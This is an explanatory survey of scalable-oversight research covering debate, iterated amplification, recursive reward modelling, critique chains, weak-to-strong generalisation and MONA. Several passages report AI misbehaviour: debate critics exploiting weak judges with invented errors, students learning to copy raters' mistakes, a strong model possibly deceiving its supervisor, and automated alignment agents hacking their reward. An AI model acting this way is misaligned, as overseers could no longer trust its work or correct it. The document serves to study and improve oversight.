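In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. Training would use these labels, but the study did not train any model. The critic could agree with an answer, while in the baseline a consultant defended its own answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then averages the two.

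Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It had no measurable effect in the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, which is worse than withholding a reward from a right answer.

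In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. The critic made those judges less careful, much as an AI's suggestion can make a person less careful.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers' explanation has changed. The May paper reports that the judge's general ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. An updated post in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a maths task and says that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold.

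Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference. Narrowing a dispute over many turns, which gives debate its theoretical power, therefore contributed little. For labelling answers that anyone can inspect, a single critique may work as well as a full debate with less effort.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

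| Study | What the critic or second debater could do | Who spoke last | Trained on verdicts | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Defend an assigned statement | Both at once | No | People improved; models varied |
| Elasky and colleagues | Agree or disagree | Both at once | No | Better in three of five pairs |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agree, but at a cost in reward | Critic | Yes | Stayed reliable |
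| Wells and colleagues | Agree, but at a cost in reward | Critic | Yes | Rejected more correct answers |

Wells and colleagues say the critic in their game exploited the judge mainly because it had the last word and wasn't rewarded for honesty. But Kenton and colleagues' main protocol had both features, and its judge didn't fail in this way. The two features therefore can't be sufficient to cause the failure, though they may be necessary.

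The length of the critiques is a more likely explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, while Kenton and colleagues set a limit of 150 words. Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a limit also failed in much the same way, so the two studies agree more than their main findings suggest.

The judge's strength probably matters too. In both studies, weaker judges accepted false critiques more readily. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the same tactics appeared, but more slowly.

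The difficulty of the problems could also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the other study could already solve most of the problems used there. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report, so it can win mainly by inventing some. Harder problems give it more chances to win honestly. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has varied difficulty while holding the other factors fixed.

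It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, had models write many answers and kept those the judge liked best. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Selecting from a model's existing answers applies milder pressure than training, which can produce tactics the model would almost never have tried at first. A fixed critic may be good enough until such tactics appear.

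Most of these experiments also kept the judge fixed. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returned to the 2018 hidden-pixel task and tested both a fixed judge and one trained on the arguments it would face. With the fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. The two methods were about equally good with the trained judge. Debate barely beat averaging the judge's guesses over random sets of pixels, which suggests that debate worked mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by narrowing the dispute to a point the judge could check.

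The training studies used models as judges, and large-scale training would have to do the same because people could not read that many debates. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and checking its predictions against people's verdicts on the same debates. How well the debaters learn from human judgement would then depend on how well the model reproduces it. Carro and colleagues' results show that people and models can respond quite differently to the same debate. Developers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with recent debates during training, since the debaters may have learned tactics that none of the original human raters had seen.

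## Breaking a hard judgement into parts people can judge

Debate takes the judge down one disputed branch of a question. Amplification instead gives a person answers to all the branches and lets them decide what those answers add up to. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed repeating this in a cycle called iterated amplification:

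1. A person receives a question and writes a smaller question that would help to answer it. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person can then ask more, up to a fixed number.
2. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Through distillation, developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The improved model becomes the assistant in step 1, and the cycle repeats.

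If *X*<sub>n</sub> is the model after *n* rounds, and Amplify(*X*<sub>n</sub>) is the person working with copies of it, each round aims for

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}(X_n)$$

The model begins by answering at random, so the person works alone and the model learns to copy their easiest answers. After that, a person working with several copies of the model should do slightly better than one copy alone, which gives the model something better to imitate. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, developers can train on the difference.

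Involving a person in every training example would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person divides questions and combines the answers. This model produces most of the training examples, while the person keeps supplying new demonstrations for it to learn from.

### One question through two rounds

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Judging them by their results would take about ten years. Suppose the designs are for a tram network, and the current model can already answer simple questions about timetables.

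In the first round, a planner has to decide which design serves the hospital better. The planner asks the model how long the journey from the station takes (19 minutes under design A, 24 under B) and how often trams run (every 20 minutes under A, every 10 under B). The planner chooses B, because a nurse who misses a tram after a night shift shouldn't have to wait 20 minutes. Developers train the model on this answer and many similar ones, until it can compare the designs for any district.

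In the second round, the planner has to decide which design is more useful to the whole city, and asks the model about districts instead of timetables. According to the model, B is better for the hospital and the suburbs, and A is better for the industrial estate. The planner chooses B because fewer people in the first two districts own cars. After more training, the model can compare the overall usefulness of two designs, and in a third round the planner could weigh usefulness against cost and risk.

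The planner made two value judgements, one about waiting times and one about people without cars. The first still affects the second round because the model learned it. But the planner no longer sees the timetables, so they wouldn't notice if the model had learned to favour frequent trams even where hardly anyone uses them.

### People consulting copies of themselves

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) describes an idealised version of this process. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH".

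Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project on dividing thought into small and mostly independent tasks, illustrates the idea with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast copies of themselves to help, each also with 15 minutes. If each copy has 100 helpers of its own, the group does about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

HCH is the target of iterated amplification, and Christiano calls it the best precise definition he knows of a person's "enlightened judgment". But it is not always well defined. For example, if everyone passes their question on unchanged, nobody does any work. A commenter also asked whether the copies might settle on an answer that persuades each copy that reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that several outcomes can be consistent with the definition when questions lead back to themselves, and that somebody would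 have to rule out the bad ones.

It is also unclear how much such a group could achieve. The same commenter asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Together the group would have about three million years of labour, but each person would have to understand their part within a day.

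### Helping people evaluate instead of answer

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a related scheme, recursive reward modelling. An agent completes a piece of work, and a person rates it with help from AI assistants. Developers fit a reward model to the ratings and train the agent to score well on it, as in RLHF. They train the assistants beforehand in the same way, on narrower tasks that people can rate with less help.

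Suppose the agent writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge whether an assistant does them well. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant uses a similar approach with a single level of decomposition. It splits each sentence into separate claims and looks for evidence on each.

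The parts have to cover everything that matters. If assistants check a tram design's cost, capacity and journey times but not its wheelchair access, the agent can learn to save money by leaving out lifts. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list what to evaluate and another could look for gaps in the list. Finding the gaps may be difficult, because AI critics are often poor at noticing omissions, as Litvak's planted errors showed.

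| | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Divides a question and combines the answers | Rates finished work |
| What the assistants do | Answer the parts | Summarise and check the work |
| What the model learns from | The combined answers, by imitation | Scores from a reward model fitted to the ratings |
| Where human values enter | Choosing what to ask and weighing the answers | Choosing what to check and weighing the reports |

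A model trained to imitate answers has less incentive to search for a person's weaknesses than one trained on scores. But Christiano and colleagues expect that many important uses of amplification would also need a learned reward, which would bring back the risk of reward hacking.

In both schemes, people do a shrinking share of the work. Leike and colleagues accept this and expect users to leave more details to automated systems as they come to trust them. Changing a human rating would still change the training signal, but the rating would depend more and more on what the assistants report.

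### The argument for trusting the result

Both schemes depend on four premises:

1. Hard judgements divide into easy ones.
2. People can judge a part without seeing the whole.
3. Errors in the parts do not build up.
4. Training preserves what made the amplified process trustworthy.

If all four hold, each round can be trustworthy because the one before it was. Leike and colleagues compare this to mathematical induction, in which a statement holds for every number if it holds for the first and each case implies the next.

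### Do hard judgements divide into easy ones?

Organisations regularly solve problems that no single member could. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, because they have no office politics or conflicting preferences and each can wait for the previous one to finish. Recursive reward modelling requires only that the evaluation can be split into parts, and evaluating something is often easier than producing it.

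But people in an organisation share much of their context, and they can change the plan when a part doesn't fit. An assembly line works because somebody already understood how to make the product. Division is harder to use as a general method of oversight, because a single question that nobody can divide may spoil the final answer. Finding a good division may also require the understanding that the person lacks, and a bad one can miss the point, as in Xu and colleagues' gardening example.

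Christiano and colleagues reply that a clumsy way of dividing a question is good enough if it helps at all, and that the trained model need not solve problems piece by piece. This is a good answer to the complaint that division is inefficient, but it doesn't help when dividing the question makes the answer worse.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a small experiment, run in autumn 2018, that tested how well people could share a problem in this way. Players each spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone new. Groups solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document left by others, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers drew no firm conclusion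 about dividing up problems, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulties.

### Can people judge a part without the whole?

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested breaking a judgement into parts, using claims about film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument without the rest of the review and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

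The researchers analysed 49 arguments and collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. With one level it was right 65% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The experts who wrote the claims worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose.

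Under one of the less strict settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The details that would have made this clear were scattered through the review, and no short quotation captured them.

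*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem with novels. A simple program cut each book into sections. A version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on the examples and the comparisons. Dividing the task meant that the raters didn't have to read the books. Without the division, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

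In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand in a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and described a marriage proposal. A rater who read only that passage could easily have made the same mistake. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier sections as context, but that can't help with a clue in a mystery novel that becomes important only at the end, or with a theme that builds up through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary.

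One remedy is to send more context with each part, but this makes the parts longer and harder to judge, until the person is facing the original problem again. Division is therefore most promising for questions whose parts need little context, such as whether a tram journey takes 19 minutes.

### Do errors build up?

Suppose a person divides a question into three parts, and people divide each part into three again, until there are four levels below the top. The number of judgements is

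$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

If each judgement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and nobody corrects any errors, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{121} \approx 30\%$$

Checking or repeating each judgement changes this a great deal:

| Arrangement | Judgements needed | Chance that all 121 results are right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 121 | 30% |
| A checker finds and fixes 90% of errors | 242 | 89% |
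| Three people vote, with independent errors | 363 | 96% |
| Three people vote, with half of each person's errors shared by all | 363 | 54% |

As with juries in debate, shared mistakes make the vote less reliable. Voting also works well only if people are already quite accurate. If each person were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, majority votes of three would have only a 3% chance of getting all 121 results right.

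Ought's judges had error rates far above 1%, and they disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false. A majority vote would therefore have accepted many bad steps. The best rule used almost the lowest estimate for each step, which let a single sceptical judge reject it.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because an error in a part doesn't always spoil the whole. The planner would still choose design B if the hospital journey took 25 minutes instead of 24. Let *s* be the chance that a wrong part makes the answer above it wrong. With three parts per question and a 1% chance of a new mistake at each step, the error rate *e* at one level satisfies

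$$e_{\text{above}} \leq 0.01 + 3s \times e_{\text{below}}$$

If *s* is 20%, the final answer has at most a 2.3% chance of being wrong after four levels, and at most a 2.5% chance after any number of levels. If *s* is more than a third, the bound rises with every level. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes would fade or grow. The answer may differ from task to task, because one false step can ruin a proof, while a cost estimate can be slightly off and still be useful.

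Persuasive errors can also be more dangerous than random ones. When assistants return conflicting claims, the person above them will tend to pass on the most convincing one. Over many levels, this selects for claims that convince people, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every assistant were honest, and independent voters might all believe the same false claim.

Errors did build up in the book project, where whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, each of which two people had read in full. These readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5. But on average the summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

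This is partly because raters compared each summary with the text directly below it, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary could therefore earn a high rating and carry the mistake upwards. Training on every level of the book was no better than training on only the first group of sections and the summary that combined them. Wu and colleagues suspect this was partly because each round of training changed the lower summaries, so the model kept receiving material unlike what it had trained on.

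### Does training preserve what made the process trustworthy?

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five kinds of puzzle to see whether it works. In one, a table gives the next item for each of 64 items, and the task is to find where a starting item leads after a given number of moves. To find the position after 12 moves, the system can ask for the position after six, and then for the position six moves after that. A computer program stood in for the person who divides the questions.

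The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide questions, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the cycle can be stable without an answer key, and that learning to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But the program always had a correct way to divide the puzzles, so the experiment is no evidence that people could do the same for real questions.

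Distillation also removes the smaller questions and answers that a reviewer could read, which made the amplified process easier to trust. The distilled model gives only the final answer, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach that answer by a different method. It might match the amplified process on its training questions but give different answers to others.

One proposed safeguard is to have the amplified overseer inspect the model during training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by copies of the model, examines it whenever the training target changes. The copies narrow the capability gap between the person and the model, but they may share the model's flaws or conceal them, as may a critic built from the model it reviews.

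*AI Alignment* (2023) splits the same difficulty for recursive reward modelling into two problems. Outer alignment is whether human feedback is good enough to produce an accurate reward model. Inner alignment is whether people can use transparency tools, which show what happens inside a model, to prevent deceptive or disastrous behaviour. Dividing questions well and avoiding errors would help only with outer alignment.

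None of these experiments ran the full cycle on the kind of realistic task people would need it for. Christiano and colleagues ran it on puzzles without a human overseer, and Ought had people judge arguments but did not train a model on the results. Wu and colleagues came closest, using real books and human ratings, but they divided the books by a fixed rule and left out the distillation step that would have trained a model to summarise a whole book directly.

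### Judging critiques of critiques

More recent work has tested individual parts of the idea. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person who can't judge an answer may be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. A critique of a long mathematical proof, for example, has already picked out the important steps.

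Thirty-two graduates worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two answers and wrote a critique that explained which reasoning was sound and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants did the same after also reading two of these critiques.

| Task | Answering alone | Critique of two answers | Critique of two critiques | Vote among first-level critiques, similar effort |
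|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the amount of work behind each answer. A critique of two critiques draws on five contributions. A vote among first-level critiques that took similar effort was only zero to four percentage points less accurate, and one question is worth 1.6 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from having more people work on each question. Participants also became more confident, and their average time on Chinese reading fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3, which gives some support to the idea that judging gets easier.

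The same participants then judged answers and critiques from AI models on questions that were hard for them. On difficult maths problems, they were right 43.8% of the time on their own, 68.8% after reading two answers from the larger model and 70.3% after also reading two of its critiques. The model's critiques were right 61.7% of the time, so people did better than if they had picked a critique at random.

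A third level lowered accuracy to 65.6% on those problems, and accuracy fell by less when people judged a smaller model's work in maths and English. These falls are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep making judgement easier. Wen and colleagues also found that AI models, which would do most of the judging in large-scale training, had notable difficulty with higher-level critiques.

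### Dividing supervision among experts

Another way to divide a judgement is to give each expert only the part within their field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such answers, even when nobody knows the correct diagnosis.

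The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether that expert's option is correct. A yes supplies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. If *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided choosing, then

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = (K - 1)\,q - (K - 2)$$

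Suppose each question has four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one on 90% of questions. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, because an AI that is wrong on 30% of questions will choose the ruled-out option in about a third of those cases, or 10% of all questions.

Ruling out an option conveys less than giving the correct answer, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of *n* correct answers when the AI's accuracy is *A*, it needs

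$$\left(1 + \frac{K - 2}{A}\right) n$$

With four options and 70% accuracy, 386 ruled-out options are as useful as 100 correct answers. With ten options, it takes about 1,243. Collecting that many could still be worthwhile if no available expert can supply the correct answers.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on established benchmarks, including medical and financial questions, and report that it can measure accuracy without the answer key. They also used its accuracy estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. Human judgement thus influenced the agents' development without any expert having to solve a whole problem.

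The method depends on experts being right about their own fields. Suppose there are four options, and experts wrongly reject their own option in a tenth of the cases where it is correct but make no other mistakes. An AI with a true accuracy of 70% would then appear to be about 64% accurate. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove this bias.

The estimate also describes average performance, so a doctor can't use it to determine whether the AI is right about a particular patient. And some illnesses involve more than one field. If a patient's symptoms come from the way a heart drug affects the kidneys, the cardiologist and the kidney specialist might each correctly say that neither organ alone is the cause, and nobody would have judged the combination.

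## Training a capable model on human judgements that contain errors

Critics, debate and amplification all try to improve a person's judgement before a model learns from it. Another approach leaves the mistakes in the training data and relies on the model to learn something better than it was shown. A model trained on millions of essays might infer from a careless teacher's marks what the teacher was trying to reward, then apply that standard more consistently than the teacher did.

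### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human supervisor:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task, which makes it a mediocre supervisor.
2. The small model labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. The researchers train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
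4. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. The results are given as performance gap recovered, with the supervisor as the baseline and a copy of the student trained on correct labels as the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in its initial training as the smallest.

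| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

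The confidence bonus rewards the student for keeping its own answer when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on all three tasks. The approach did worst at predicting people's preferences, which is the reward model's job in RLHF and the closest of the three tasks to real oversight.

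The language results may also be too optimistic, because the students had already been trained on a lot of human writing that contained good answers. An image experiment avoided this problem by using a student first trained on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, against 74.9% for a student trained on correct labels. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered about 42% of the gap.

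### Scattered and concentrated mistakes

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 code changes as safe or unsafe and get 200 wrong. Suppose also that 200 of the changes share a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database, which makes them unsafe.

| | Mistakes scattered | Mistakes concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the 200 flawed changes | 160 right, 40 wrong | 200 wrong |
| Labels on the other 800 changes | 640 right, 160 wrong | 800 right |
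| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a student that learns the usual label for each kind of change | 100% | 80% |

If the mistakes are scattered, the student can't predict which 40 of the 200 flawed changes the reviewers will call safe, so the rule that best fits the labels is the correct one, that such changes are unsafe. If the reviewers have never heard of the flaw, they call all 200 changes safe and the student learns to do the same, and ten times as many labels would only reinforce the error.

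Random labelling mistakes average out only if each kind of case has enough examples. With five examples and a 20% error rate, there is about a 6% chance that most of the labels are wrong.

Burns and colleagues tested the same contrast by changing which labels were wrong while keeping their overall accuracy fixed. Students trained on labels with random mistakes became much more accurate than the labels, but they hardly improved on a supervisor whose mistakes were easy to reproduce. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, and the confidence bonus raised it only to 4.6%.

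These results matter because a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say. It could learn to predict whether the rater would call something safe instead of whether it is safe, and this would match the labels better. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. This is encouraging, but the mistakes came from a small language model, and a future system may be able to imitate human mistakes much more easily.

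Longer training can also teach a student more of its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovery by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

### When disagreement is a sign of improvement

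A student that has improved on its supervisor must disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the amount of disagreement is also a minimum for the improvement:

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

Error here is the average squared distance from the truth, and disagreement is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

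Suppose a supervisor estimates that two bug fixes will take 4 and 10 hours, when each really takes 6. The student treats the two fixes as equally hard, so it must give both the same estimate, and the best fit to the supervisor's estimates is their average, 7. The supervisor's mean squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, the student's mean squared disagreement with the supervisor is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9, and the student's own error is 1² = 1. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it could not reproduce the supervisor's mistake of rating one fix as harder than the other.

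Now suppose the supervisor was right and the fixes do take 4 and 10 hours. The student still answers 7 and the disagreement is still 9, but the student's error is 9 and the supervisor's is zero. The labels and the student's answers are the same in both situations, so nobody could use them alone to tell which situation they were in.

The theorem rules out the second situation by assuming that the student can represent the truth. It also assumes that the student fits the labels as closely as it can, and that any blend of two sets of answers it could give is also a set it could give. The last condition holds if developers retrain only the final layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for a student that can only come close to the truth and sees a limited number of labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization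 Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, which covers labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed. The confidence bonus is a further complication because it rewards the student for disagreeing with the labels. The student therefore no longer fits them as closely as it can, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its disagreements are improvements.

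### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the student's improvement, and more than one may be right. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and supply the harder ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also uses differences in knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one for developers to choose, because the best choice depends on which of a supervisor's errors the student will pick up.

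Other work tries to train on fewer bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has the strong model identify which questions it needs the weak labels for. This improved results, but it removes the supervisor's influence wherever the model seems to know the answer, and the paper warns that the selection may fail if a strong model deceives its supervisor. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) cleans up the weak model's answers by comparing that model's behaviour before and after its alignment training, and reports consistent gains across model families.

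*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. Its method searches for a consistent set of answers that the model can predict from one another. On a task where models far outperform people, the method was right 80% of the time, which matched training on correct labels. Human labels were right about 60% of the time. The researchers also tested the method on a task designed to make it fail, in which the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems indicated this preference, so people would have had to supply it.

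Even for factual questions, a model's answers may be consistent with each other but reflect something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that a dataset may contain a feature that is more salient to the model than truth and that people can't detect.

The highest recovery comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude searched for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. The Claude agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agents hacked their reward in ways it had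 not anticipated. The agents could also submit their attempts to a server that scored them. Measuring the gap this way requires correct answers, so a developer could not run the same search on a task that nobody can check.

### Which way the model moved

A developer who trains on human labels needs evidence that the model departed from them in the right direction. For yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two is right whenever the model and the person disagree. If *d* is the share of cases on which they disagree and *w* is the share of those disagreements in which the model is right, then

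$$\text{model's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = d\,(2w - 1)$$

Suppose the model and the person disagree on 15% of cases. Experts settle a random sample of 60 disagreements and find the model right in 42, or 70%. The model is then about 6 percentage points more accurate than the person, with a plausible range of 2 to 9 points. Checking only disagreements is efficient, but it can't reveal mistakes that both make, such as the 200 flawed code changes. Checking a smaller sample of the cases where they agree would help find those.

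If no expert can settle the disagreements, the developer has to rely on evidence from easier questions, which may not carry over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before.

Labels that express a preference need a different test, because the person's considered preference is the standard for correctness. If someone wants poems about the sun, a model is wrong to write about something else, even if it scores those poems as better. A developer could change such a preference throughout the labels, train a second model and check whether its behaviour changes to match. If it doesn't, the person's judgement no longer affects what the model learns.

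### Interpreting a rating through the rater's beliefs

People may accurately rate what they think happened but be wrong about what did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such praise to the grasp the evaluators believed they saw. The AI would then learn to grasp the ball instead of holding the hand in front of it.

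They assume that a person values a piece of work by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it:

$$\text{rating} = \sum (\text{believed strength of feature}) \times (\text{weight})$$

$$\text{true value} = \sum (\text{actual strength of feature}) \times (\text{weight})$$

The weights are the same in both lines. If developers know what the rater believed, they can work out the weights from the ratings and apply them to what the AI really did.

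Suppose a reviewer gives a program a score of 5 because it works, but misses a security flaw. We can infer from the score that working code is worth 5 to the reviewer, but not what a flaw is worth. A flaw could be worth −8 or +8 and the score would be the same. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for all the differences in value that the ratings can't rule out.

The reviewer then notices the same kind of flaw in another working program and gives it −3. Since working code is worth 5, the flaw must be worth −8, so the first program is also worth −3. Ordinary training would learn from the two scores, 5 and −3, that working programs with this flaw are worth about 1.

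The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs together cover every combination of features that can occur. Raters can miss some flaws, but they have to recognise each kind at least some of the time. The method therefore can't help the reviewers who had never heard of the database flaw. Showing raters obvious examples of each known problem would help, but not with problems nobody has thought of.

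The harder requirement is knowing what the rater believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representation of the work as a list of the work's features. To represent the rater's view, they would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. The problem is simpler when the rater sees only a video and the developer has the full record. The developer can then train the reward model on the video alone, so that it learns from the same evidence the rater had.

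Human judgement keeps its influence if the system has a good model of the rater's beliefs, because a different rating still leads to different weights. A bad model of those beliefs could turn a correct judgement into its opposite. If a rater notices a flaw and rightly decides that it is harmless, but the model indicates that the rater missed it, the system will discount the decision. Developers would need to ask raters what they noticed, at least for a sample of cases.

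### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent that takes many steps can exploit a rater's mistakes in a way that no single step reveals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, address this with myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the total of all later rewards. MONA trains each step to increase only

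$$\text{immediate reward} + \text{overseer's approval}$$

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose purpose makes sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off later.

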